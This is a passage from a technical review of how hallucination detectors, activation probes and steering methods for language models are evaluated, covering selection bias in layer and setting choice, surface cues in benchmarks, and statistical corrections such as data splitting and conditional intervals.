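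Those counts are less vulnerable to bias, because training rewarded only the repairs and did not directly push Gemma's ordinary answers to exploit Gemini's errors. Gemini could still judge those answers differently if training or inserted repairs changed the kind of claims Gemma makes, for example by making them vaguer.

The comparison between the probes and Gemma's own ratings may also be biased, because Gemini did the grading and only the probes had learned from Gemini's grades. Part of the probes' 12-point advantage may therefore reflect agreement with Gemini instead of better repairs.

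Prasad and colleagues also tested whether training had made the reward probes unreliable. They chose among the trained model's repairs using either its own activations or the original model's. The system successfully repaired 55.3% of caught false claims with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the original's. The model had therefore not learned to produce activations that mislead the probes. But a wrong repair that reads convincingly could score well with both sets of activations and with Gemini, so this test does not address the shared grader.

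The evidence indicates that the system makes fewer claims that Gemini labels false and that the probes still work after training. It also suggests that most of the reduction does not depend on the repairs being correct. Measuring the exact size of the reduction, and especially the success rate of the repairs, would require a grader that was not used in training the probes.

### Gains from choosing among finished answers

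In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by using questions with known answers, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions per model. For each question, they selected the answer that a linear probe scored highest.

For each model, the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers matched the reference answer exactly, and a judge model identified the incorrect ones. The researchers removed test questions from the training set and used about 200 further questions to choose the probe's layer. The same judge graded the final results, but it compared each answer with the reference instead of relying on its own knowledge. The researchers checked 1,080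 verdicts by hand and estimated that 91% to 100% of the answers marked correct were in fact correct, depending on the type of question.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Answer the model considers most probable | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

The headline result is an average relative gain of 12% over greedy decoding, or 2.5 percentage points, with relative gains ranging from 4% to 17% across the three models. The average gain was 1.4 points over choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, which requires no probe. It was 10.4 points over a random sample, but few developers would return a random sample when greedy decoding does so much better.

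The probe recovered 34% of the possible gain over random picks, compared with 29% for the model's own probabilities. The probe's gain is modest, given that the system had to generate 1,000 answers to achieve it.

The results were also limited because the reference answer was missing from the 1,000 samples for 64% of questions. When the researchers added it to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, so the probe could often identify an answer that the model almost never produced. Some of this increase may come from the training data, because the probe could have learned to score reference-style wording higher. Every correct training answer used the reference's exact wording, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces unusual text.

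A more surprising gain comes from Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, where the better selector had the lower AUROC. The score has no trained weights. It treats a model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, as a network of links between tokens. It then splits the activations into patterns across this network, ordered from smooth to rough. In a smooth pattern, strongly linked tokens have similar values. If e_m is the strength of pattern m, the score is

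HFER = (sum of e_m over the rougher half of the patterns) / (sum of e_m over all patterns)

A lower high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) suggests that a proof is valid. Noël used HFER to choose among 16 proofs that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for each problem in MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems written in the formal language Lean.

| Selection method | Selected proofs that were valid | AUROC |
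|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.4% | |
| Log probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Both combined | 37.1% | 0.988 |

Noël's explanation is that log probability fails to penalize confident errors, which are fluent but incoherent proofs that can rank first among 16 candidates. HFER may make more mistakes lower in the ranking, where they don't affect which proof is selected.

The data behind the AUROCs could also explain the reversal. The main detection set began with 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid proofs written by models. Log probability could separate these partly by distinguishing human-written from model-written text, which doesn't help with selection, where a model wrote every candidate. In either case, a developer relying on the AUROC would have picked the worse of the two selectors.

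A further problem is that the detector helped determine the labels. Noël examined proofs that Lean had rejected but the spectral scores had classified as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them per model as valid. Some had been rejected for technical reasons, either a missing import or a time limit. But in an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 14% were incomplete proofs in which the model admitted failure. Relabelling only proofs that the detector accepted and Lean rejected raises the detector's measured accuracy. The gain of 4.4 points could be too large if the revised labels were also used to judge the selected proofs, but the relabelling would not affect it if they were judged by Lean alone.

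### Choosing without a gain

A detector can also choose well on one task and fail on another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 multiple-choice science questions, using the benchmark's answer key for labels. On separate questions from the same benchmark, choosing the option with the highest score along this direction was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing by log probability across five models.

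They then applied the direction to TriviaQA, where the model had to write its own answers. It produced five candidates per question, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling. The candidates selected using the direction exactly matched the reference answer on 35.3% of questions, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding alone. A perfect selector would have reached 46.7%, so there were enough correct candidates for selection to improve on greedy decoding.

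Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to format, because they derived the direction from short answer options, while the model wrote answers of varying length, often as full sentences. They propose using examples in the same format but did not test this. The change of task could also have contributed. In another of their tests, the science direction performed 11 to 27 points worse than log probability at choosing sentence endings, even though that task was also multiple-choice. The wrong answers could have mattered too, since exam writers composed the science distractors, whereas the TriviaQA errors were answers the model itself was likely to generate.

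Exact-match grading may also have marked some correct choices as wrong. In the *Inside-Out* data, Gekhman and colleagues found that exact match recognised only 19% to 40% of correct answers, depending on the type of question. TriviaQA lists alternative wordings for many answers, so the problem is probably smaller there.

Results from Kirin's looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, show how a probe's gain can disappear when the baseline is stronger. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 held-out questions, but selection using surface features did so for 35. A program that checks truth tables labelled the answers and graded the selections, so a judge's errors could not affect both the probe and its grades.

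Kirin found a similar result earlier in the reasoning. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A simple classifier that used only the words in the question and those tokens did so in 75%. The activations contained information about individual answers, but on this test the visible text was just as informative.

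The probe was more useful for abstention. When the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, accuracy on those questions rose by 4.2 points. But once several finished answers to a question were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond the agreement among them.

Labels can be wrong even when a program assigns them. In one of Kirin's tests on school mathematics, a limit of 224 tokens cut off many answers, and only 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable conclusion were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly learn to predict which answers get cut off, so it could appear to select correct answers while actually selecting short ones.

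### Detection without control

A detector's score can help choose among finished answers if it only carries information about their correctness. For editing activations to work, the edited direction must also affect what the model writes. A probe can detect a by-product of an error, and changing that by-product does nothing useful if it has no influence on later computation.

In the study of seven models by Roy, Misra and colleagues, the detectors worked, but adding a probe-derived direction corrected none of the wrong answers, which is consistent with this explanation. Kirin also tried several less direct methods, including starting new branches from altered hidden states and running extra loops on questions the probe marked as difficult. Training a small adapter to respond to a probe-derived direction did not improve the answers either. These were limited tests on one family of small models,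 so they do not rule out stronger methods.

In *Features as Rewards*, the classification probe only triggers requests for repairs, which the model writes as ordinary text, so the system does not need the probe's direction to control the model. A detector that is useless for activation editing could still be useful for triggering corrections, and a failed editing experiment is therefore weak evidence about its value for that purpose.

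## Audits of how detectors and interventions were tuned

Before a detector scores answers for users, its developers choose which layer to read, which parts of the model to edit, where to set the threshold and how strongly to steer, usually by keeping the settings that scored best. The winner's curse applies to these choices as it does to best-of-N selection, except that the candidates are settings instead of answers.

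### Reporting the best of many layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would have a true AUROC of 0.75. Developers measure each probe with a standard error of 0.02, which is typical for a test with about 300 correct and 300 incorrect answers, and report the best one. On average they will report

0.75 + 0.02·√(1 − r)·κ₃₂

where κ₃₂ = 2.07 is the same κ_N as in best-of-N selection and r is the correlation between the errors of any two layers. If the errors are independent, the reported AUROC is about 0.79. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.77, because shared errors don't affect the choice. Correlated errors are more realistic, since developers test every probe on the same answers and each layer builds on the one before it.

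The inflation grows slowly as developers try more settings. Trying each layer at three token positions and with five penalties gives 480 settings, and the best would score about 0.81 if their errors were independent or 0.78 if they were correlated. Choosing the highest-scoring setting does no harm, since all the settings are equally good, but the score the developers report is too high.

Good layers tend to be close in quality. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the best layer of a 4-billion-parameter model, layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.726, with a 95% interval (0.708 to 0.745) that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. If ten of these layers were equally good and the errors in their AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, reporting the best would overstate the AUROC by only about 0.006. Layer 23 was also the best in an 8-billion-parameter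 model, which suggests that the choice was not entirely due to chance.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much choosing a probe's layer on the test data inflates its score. They trained probes on three models and three datasets with between 4,135 and 20,000 labelled answers. They estimated the inflation at 0.010 or less using a nested procedure, which chooses layers without the test answers. A probe on the middle layer, which requires no search, had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the layer that did best on the test data.

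Researchers can avoid this inflation with little extra work. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of their model by cross-validation on the training data, so their evaluation sets could not influence which layer they chose. In contrast, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the AUROC of the best layer for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It averages results over three random seeds before choosing the layer, which reduces noise from training but does not remove any error that the seeds share because they use the same questions.

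### Small tuning sets

The inflation is much larger when developers tune on few questions and reuse them for many decisions. Hu and Tang measured it when tuning a model's instructions rather than probes. In each of 20 generations, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instruction. The system scored them on the same selection set every time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' queries (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems.

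Hu and Tang scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times.

The reported gains were least reliable when the starting point was already good. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that started with a competent instruction, and for GEPA, an existing tool for optimising instructions, restarted from its own best result.

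| Method and task | Selection questions | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting loop, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Rewriting loop, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Rewriting loop, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

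Only 5% of the loop's TREC rewrites were real improvements on the competent instruction, so a high score on 16 questions was mostly luck.

A small selection set can also lead to worse choices. In the main TREC experiment, the held-out gain of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 13.7 points to 24.2 when the selection set grew from 16 questions to 256. On the mathematics task, more questions did not clearly help.

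Hu and Tang found that 64 questions never used for selection were enough to remove the average bias in the reported gain. Scoring both the starting and the current instruction on them takes 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the number a loop with 16 questions uses on its candidates. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

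These figures can't be applied directly to probes. The loop could try up to 80 instructions and based new ones on earlier winners, while a layer search chooses from a fixed list of layers whose errors are closely related. A layer search would therefore probably inflate results less for the same number of questions. Tuning the strength of an edit is more like tuning an instruction, because each strength can change the answers the model writes.

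### The tuning of inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, shows how many such choices a single steering method can involve. The method edits attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Li and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers.

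Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data. During generation, they shifted the outputs of only the K best heads, each by α standard deviations along that head's difference-of-means direction.

The best head's probe was right on 83.3% of validation answers. This figure is somewhat too high because it is the highest among 1,024 heads, but luck explains little of the probe's accuracy. If no head carried any information, the best would have scored about 55% on the roughly 1,180 validation answers.

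The main tests divided the questions into two halves. The development half was used to choose the heads and directions, and the other half was used to test them. The halves then swapped roles, and the results were combined. Each development half was further split 4:1 into answers for training the probes and answers for ranking the heads.

| Choice | Data used | Separate from the test questions? |
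|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 80% of the development half | Yes |
| Ranking of heads | The other 20% of the development half | Yes |
| Steering directions | The whole development half | Yes |
| Number of heads (K) and strength (α) | 10% of TruthfulQA, or 81 questions | Not established |

The two-fold procedure prevents the most obvious leaks, because no question is used to choose the heads or directions later tested on it. The inner split also prevents a head from ranking highly just because its probe memorised its training answers. If answers to the same question fell on both sides of the inner split, the ranking could still favour the wrong heads, which would make the method less effective but would not bias its test result.

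Li and colleagues sampled 5% of TruthfulQA for training and 5% for validation, 81 questions in all. They tried various values of K and α, and settled on 48 heads (K) and a strength of 15 (α). The two test halves together make up the whole benchmark, so the tuning questions would be in the test unless someone removed them. Li and colleagues do not report removing them. They also describe their appendix of two-fold results as a complete list of the questions, which suggests that the 81 were included.

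This overlap probably accounts for at most a small part of the reported effect. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to comment. In a two-fold comparison, this score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. About 41 of the 81 tuning questions, or 5% of the benchmark, were used to score the settings. If tuning inflated the score on those 41 by 15 points, the overall result would be less than one point too high. In the extreme case, where all 81 counted as successes only because of the tuning, the overlap would explain about 10 of the 11.8 points.

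As a control in the same comparison, Li and colleagues also tuned the strength for random directions. The best result was 31.2%, only 0.7 points above the unsteered model. This suggests that tuning alone raises scores little, but random edits barely changed the model's behaviour, so their scores could vary less by chance than those of an effective edit.

Li and colleagues also used the two-fold test results to choose how to compute the direction. They compared several methods and used the best, the difference of means, for their other experiments. It was 7.5 points ahead of the probe's own direction, so choosing between the two probably added little bias.

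Tests on other benchmarks avoid these problems, because Li and colleagues kept the directions and settings from TruthfulQA. Accuracy at choosing the true answer rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The gain on TruthfulQA was 3.1 points. The effect on multiple-choice questions therefore does not depend on tuning on the test benchmark, but these results provide little evidence about the much larger gains in written answers.

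*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) tuned its settings more carefully than earlier work, using 326 TruthfulQA questions for training, 82 for tuning and 407 for testing. But it reused the settings published in 2023 for its comparison with inference-time intervention. Those settings may have been chosen using some of the test questions, but they may also have suited the newer experiments poorly, so the comparison could be biased for or against inference-time intervention.

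*IDEEA* (2026), which adapts the steering direction to each input, based its main results on tuning with 80% of the questions and scoring on the other 20%, in rotation. Tuning and scoring on the whole set gave very similar scores, which is some evidence that tuning bias can be small with hundreds of questions and a modest number of settings.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA and HaluEval

Even when tuning and test questions are kept apart, a probe may not have learned to recognise false answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six simple features of an answer's text, covering negation, hedging, length and word variety. The classifier used neither the question nor a language model. On the 790 pairs of true and false answers in the current two-choice version of TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 68.9% and its AUROC was 0.715.

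The number of negations was the most useful feature, and removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.641. TruthfulQA's questions often contain a false assumption, so the true answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negative answers are often natural, but the classifier could use this pattern without any information about the subject.

The cues in HaluEval, a benchmark that includes false answers written to sound plausible, are far stronger. On its question-answering part, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973. False answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for correct ones. The probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* scored at least 0.997 on this benchmark, which is far above chance (0.5) but less than 0.03 above the six features.

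A clean split does not remove such cues, because they appear in both the training and held-out data. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's true answers contain a negation, compared with 30% of its false ones. A detector that uses only negation has an AUROC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.70, and it will score about the same on held-out questions. Splitting by question prevents a detector from memorising individual questions, but not from learning a pattern that holds across them. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to each question in the same fold, and their classifier still reached 0.715.

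Some common checks also miss these cues. Lee and colleagues trained probes on randomly assigned labels and got an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level, as expected. That test can reveal a faulty procedure, but it can't show whether a probe relies on negation, because random labels also break the link between negation and truth. They also tested whether answer length alone could predict the labels, and it scored only 0.546 on TruthfulQA. This rules out length as the main explanation, but negation is the stronger cue on that benchmark.

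A better test is to have the model write its own answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which place a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A control that used only the answers' wording scored 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper's own probe, which reads how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format. When the model wrote its answers freely, the same method scored 0.62.

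Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a few supervised probes do detect real errors, mainly because these probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which they treat as a set of freely written answers. The audit by Namjoo and colleagues casts doubt on this. HaluBench copies 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and the six text features alone predict the labels of those examples with an AUROC of 0.971. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control scored 0.77 on the 500 HaluBench examples they used. How much of the 0.91 reflects surface cues depends on how many of those 500 came from HaluEval.

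Lee and colleagues found an even sharper drop in a small pilot with 817 examples. A probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared TruthfulQA answers. The difference-of-means direction from those answers scored 0.477, no better than chance, on answers the model had written itself. The two scores come from different detectors, and a single direction usually scored lower than a full probe even on prepared answers, averaging 0.834. The drop is still large, and it matters for steering because best-of-N selection and triggered correction both work on answers the model has written.

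A steering method can also inherit the cue. When asked what happened to Paul McCartney on November 9, 1966, LLaMA-7B originally answered that he had been arrested for marijuana possession. With inference-time intervention, it answered that he was not arrested on that date, which counted as true. This change could come from a direction that makes the model more truthful or from one that makes it deny more often. Gains on other benchmarks suggest that the intervention did more than increase negation, but this evidence is weaker for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where GPT-4 wrote the false answers and may have introduced other cues.

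Namjoo and colleagues propose repeatedly removing the answer pair that contributes most to the cues and retraining the classifier until the measured AUROC is low enough, then restoring any pairs they can. This left 476 pairs, on which the six features had an AUROC of 0.528. Because the same measurement determined when to stop, 0.528 may slightly understate the remaining cues. Other cues may also remain, since the procedure targets only these six features.

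### Detectors that recognise the task

Spurious correlations can also come from the prompt. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors tested on RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs based on supplied material, in which people marked unsupported statements. The dataset mixes question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text outputs contained unsupported statements, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

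Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that uses only the task type, labeling every data-to-text output as hallucinated and every other output as sound.

| Detector | AUROC, all tasks together |
|---|---|
| Task type only | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA (probe on hidden states) | 0.704 |
| SEP (probe trained to predict uncertainty) | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP (attention and internal changes), by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by passage | 0.746 |

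The token version of ReDeEP scored 0.395 on data-to-text, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries. Its overall score was higher than all three, for the same reason that a pooled AUROC can exceed the within-question AUROC. Information about the task is easy to find because data-to-text prompts contain a distinctive data format, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified these prompts perfectly.

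Some signal remained within tasks. Simple linear probes scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on the three tasks, but these figures are for the best-performing layer, so they too include some selection bias. The signal did not carry over to other data. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

ReDeEP's settings did not always carry over between datasets. With LLaMA-3 8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when tuned for Dolly, but 0.501 with the settings chosen for RAGTruth. The two datasets may need different settings, or the tuning may have fitted chance patterns in each. Either way, a developer without labelled data from the intended use should not expect to match the tuned score. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another, which can expose dataset-specific cues that would appear in both parts of a single split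 dataset.

### False improvements from a poorly tuned baseline

Comparing a probe with a simpler baseline can show whether the internal signal adds anything only if the baseline is tuned equally well. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, tested such comparisons in cases where they knew the signal added nothing.

The study examined image classifiers, not language models. Its internal signals described routing, which is how the network directs information through its parts for each image. Researchers often find that a probe predicts errors better when it uses such signals along with the model's confidence, and conclude that routing contains information that the confidence lacks.

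To create a case with no such information, Liang and colleagues took 10,000 images per model and split them in half. On the first half, they fitted a logistic function that predicts the probability that the model's answer is correct from its confidence. In the second half, they replaced the real correctness labels with random draws from this function, so an image with a predicted probability of 0.8 had an 80% chance of being labelled correct. The routing signals were real and still correlated with confidence, but they contained no information about the new labels beyond what confidence already provided.

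Liang and colleagues then ran a standard comparison, training one probe on confidence alone and another on confidence plus routing. They padded the first probe's inputs with zeros so that both probes had the same number, and scored them on held-out images. They counted an improvement only if the 95% intervals for two measures of prediction error both excluded zero. They found an improvement in 308 of 600 tests (51%) when the probes were small neural networks, and in none when the probes were linear.

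Most of the apparent benefit of routing came from stopping the baseline, the confidence-only probe, too early. The software used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep, but the comparison scored the predicted probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so two versions can be equally accurate even if one gives much worse probabilities. In runs of 100 training rounds, this rule kept the confidence-only probe from round 18 on average, when its probabilities were still poor, and the probe with routing from round 37.

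Liang and colleagues confirmed this by choosing different versions from the same training runs. Choosing by accuracy produced false improvements in 50 of 120 tests, while choosing by log loss, the error measure that logistic regression minimises, produced none. In a second implementation, choosing by accuracy produced false improvements in 80 of 120 tests even when they replaced the routing signals with random numbers.

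Shuffling the routing signals among images, a common control, did not reliably expose the problem. In 308 of 1,920 tests across four different descriptions of the model's output, the neural-network probe with real routing appeared better than one with shuffled routing.

Fixing the selection rule made the comparison safe but insensitive. When Liang and colleagues added a small routing signal, worth about 0.005 in log loss, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 trials. A different test detected it in 21 of the 40. That test repeatedly reassigns the routing signals while preserving their estimated relationship with the outputs, then checks whether the real assignment predicts errors better than the reassigned ones. It rarely raised false alarms, but it depends on a good estimate of how the signals relate to the outputs.

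Linear probes trained without early stopping do not have this fault, so most of the hidden-state detectors described earlier are unaffected. But it could affect any neural-network probe that developers compare with a confidence or text baseline under the same stopping rule. On the real correctness labels, none of the 22 groups of image classifiers passed all the checks that Liang and colleagues had specified in advance. Five groups showed some evidence of extra information under the more sensitive test, and in four of them the evidence persisted under two other ways of estimating the relationship between routing and outputs.

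## Selective inference and data splitting: what each correction repairs

The simplest way to correct for tuning is to test the final setting on new questions. But labelled questions are often scarce, and sometimes the only available results come from the data used to choose the setting. Statisticians have developed methods for both situations. The methods differ in their assumptions, how much precision they lose and how well they handle candidates with correlated errors, such as probes on neighbouring layers.

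### Double dipping

Double dipping, or circular analysis, means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. A neuroscientist does this by picking the brain regions that responded most strongly to an image and then reporting how strongly they responded in the same recordings. A developer makes the same mistake by picking the layer whose probe is most accurate on a set of answers and then reporting that probe's accuracy on the same answers.

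Selective inference produces valid estimates and intervals for quantities that an analyst chose after seeing the data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace concern about such choices to at least 1949, when Koopmans noted that analysts use data to help choose which hypotheses to test on those same data. In 1992 Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community." Much of the early work on remedies concerned regression, where analysts choose which variables to include and then test the ones they kept.

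Selection biases an estimate less when one candidate is clearly best. Neufeld and colleagues simulated experiments in which an analyst picks the highest of several estimates and puts an ordinary 90% interval around it. When the candidates' true values were equal, the interval contained the winner's true value in fewer than 1% of simulations. When the true values differed greatly, it did so in 89%, because the same candidate nearly always won and chance hardly affected the choice.

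### Stating the target first

The size of the winner's curse depends on whether the team is estimating the value of the setting it chose, the value of the best setting, or the gain over a control. A correction designed for one of these targets can be wrong for another.

*Valuing Winners* compared corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting, a form of data splitting, worked best for estimating the chosen option's value with little bias when the options were similar, and no correction was needed when they were very different. Comparing uncorrected estimates from all the data was always the best way to choose an option. A team can therefore use all its tuning questions to choose a setting and correct only the number it reports. Corrections that remove bias also tend to add noise, which can make it harder to show that a new setting beats the current system.

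The direction of the bias in an estimated gain over a control depends on whether the team selected the control or the steered system for its high score. Suppose the team picks the best of several prompts as its control, and that prompt scores 73% although its true accuracy is 70%. The team then adds steering, which raises true accuracy to 71%. If steering changes some of the answers that were right by luck, the steered system might score 72% on the same questions. The measured effect would then be −1 point, although the true effect is +1. Choosing the best of several steering strengths against one fixed prompt biases the estimate upward instead.

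*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies the case where the selected system is the baseline. A developer picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains that model further, and wants to know whether the update helped. Chen and Li use McNemar's test, which counts the answers that the update corrected (b) and the ones it made wrong (c), and ignores the rest. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With 12 corrected and 3 made wrong, it is 0.018.

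Chen and Li prove that reusing the selection questions keeps the chance of approving a useless update at or below 5%, however correlated the candidates' errors are. The proof requires independent questions, a winner chosen purely by its score, and an update recipe fixed before anyone sees the results. A steering setting fixed in advance for every prompt would fit this description, but one tuned on the same questions would not. Reuse also saves computation, since 256 new evaluations give 256 comparisons instead of 128. But in the two main experiments, reuse did not demonstrably improve decisions compared with a fresh test on the same budget.

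### Conditional intervals and the cost of near-ties

Suppose two steering settings show measured gains of 6 and 5 points in a test, each with a standard error of 2 and with independent errors. The ordinary 95% interval for the higher-scoring setting is 6 ± 1.96 × 2, or 2.1 to 9.9. This interval does not account for the fact that the team would have reported the other setting if this one had scored below 5.

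A conditional interval takes this into account. It treats the runner-up's score as fixed at 5 and asks which true gains are compatible with a score of 6, given that only scores above 5 would have won. The winner's score Y then follows a normal distribution with everything below 5 cut off. For a true gain μ,

P(Y ≥ 6 | Y > 5) = [1 − Φ((6 − μ)/2)] / [1 − Φ((5 − μ)/2)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The lower limit is the μ that makes this probability 2.5%, which is about −9. The upper limit, where the probability is 97.5%, is 9.6. The μ that makes it 50% is 3.9, which can replace 6 as the central estimate.

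A lower limit of −9 looks absurd, because a setting that harmful would almost never score above 5. But the method disregards how unlikely the win was. It considers only what happens once the setting has won, and a setting with a true gain of −9 that somehow scored above 5 would still score above 6 in 2.5% of cases. The only evidence left is the one-point margin, so the interval depends heavily on how close the runner-up came:

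| Runner-up's gain | Conditional 95% interval for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 to 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 9.9 |
| 5 | −9.0 to 9.6 |
| 5.9 | −142 to 7.0 |

When the winner is far ahead, the correction barely widens the interval. Near a tie, the interval becomes too wide to be useful, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average length of such intervals is infinite.

These figures assume independent errors, but errors are rarely independent when layers or steering strengths are tested on the same questions. If the two errors have a known correlation r, the cut-off moves from 5 to 6 − 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.8 it is 1, and the lower limit rises from −9.0 to 1.7. The shared error cancels when the team compares the settings, so a one-point lead is stronger evidence of a real difference. Conditional intervals can therefore suit correlated layers, but only if the team knows the correlations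 well. Even then, among 32 layers, the runner-up may be very close relative to the smaller error in the difference.

### Splitting the questions

With a single split, the team chooses everything on one part of the questions and measures the result on the other. Neufeld and colleagues show that this too gives valid conditional intervals without a special formula, assuming only that the two parts are independent. The team can choose among any number of layers, however correlated, by any method, including looking at graphs and using judgment.

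Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. Measuring the gain on half the questions raises the standard error from 2 points to 2.8, which widens the interval from ±3.9 points to ±5.5. The selection also rests on less data. To plan the size of the test set, a team can estimate how often steering changes whether an answer is correct. If it does so for 20% of questions, measuring a small gain to within ±3 points takes about 850 questions.

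The team has to split the data by question, not by answer. Suppose a model always answers half of its questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. If the split put answers to the same question in both parts, a probe that only memorises questions would have a held-out AUROC of 1, but it would score 0.5 on new questions. Splitting by answer also makes confidence intervals too narrow. If the correctness of answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.6, then 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 questions, estimate average accuracy only as precisely as 156 independent answers would.

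**Nested cross-validation** uses every question for both selection and testing, but never for both in the same round. The team divides the questions into, say, five folds. It holds out one fold, chooses the layer and penalty by ordinary cross-validation on the other four, trains the probe on those four, and tests it on the held-out fold. It repeats this for each fold and averages the results. Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates AUROC. For the 480 settings in the earlier example, five inner folds would require 12,000 probe fits, which is practical for linear probes but not for steering methods that must generate new answers each time.

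The result describes the whole tuning procedure, because each fold may select a different layer. The final probe is trained on all the questions, so it has no test score of its own. This makes little difference when several layers perform about equally well.

**Cross-fitting** also trains a probe on some folds and applies it to the remaining one, but does so to supply scores for a further calculation. Every answer gets a score from a probe that was not trained on its question. This protection is lost if the team first chooses the layer using all the data and cross-fits only the weights. Each fold's scores come from a different probe and may be on a different scale, so it is safer to compute AUROC within each fold and then average.

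Averaging over folds gives a more precise estimate than a single split, but the confidence interval must account for the training data the folds share. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, derive a large-sample test for a cross-fitted statistic of the same form as AUROC. The test is valid if the trained classifier is stable, which roughly means that changing one training example has little effect on it. A penalised linear probe on a fixed layer may well be stable, but this is less certain when the layer is chosen from several that are nearly tied, because a few questions can change which one is selected.

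**Repeated splits** address another weakness of the single split. A different random division can reverse its conclusion, most likely when the effect is moderate. Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable, but the splits all reuse the same questions, so their results are correlated. If the correlation between any two splits is 0.5, the average of 200 has a standard error 0.71 times that of one split. An analyst who treated the splits as independent would use 0.07 instead.

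Guo and Shah (2024) show in *Rank-transformed subsampling* that averaging the test statistics from several splits and comparing the average with the usual threshold for one test can double the rate of false positives. A rule that allows for the worst possible dependence between splits is valid but can be less powerful than a single split. Their method reruns the whole procedure on subsets of the data to estimate how the split results depend on each other, then sets the threshold accordingly. It works with any number of correlated layers if each rerun includes the layer search, but it requires much more computation.

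### Adding noise instead of splitting

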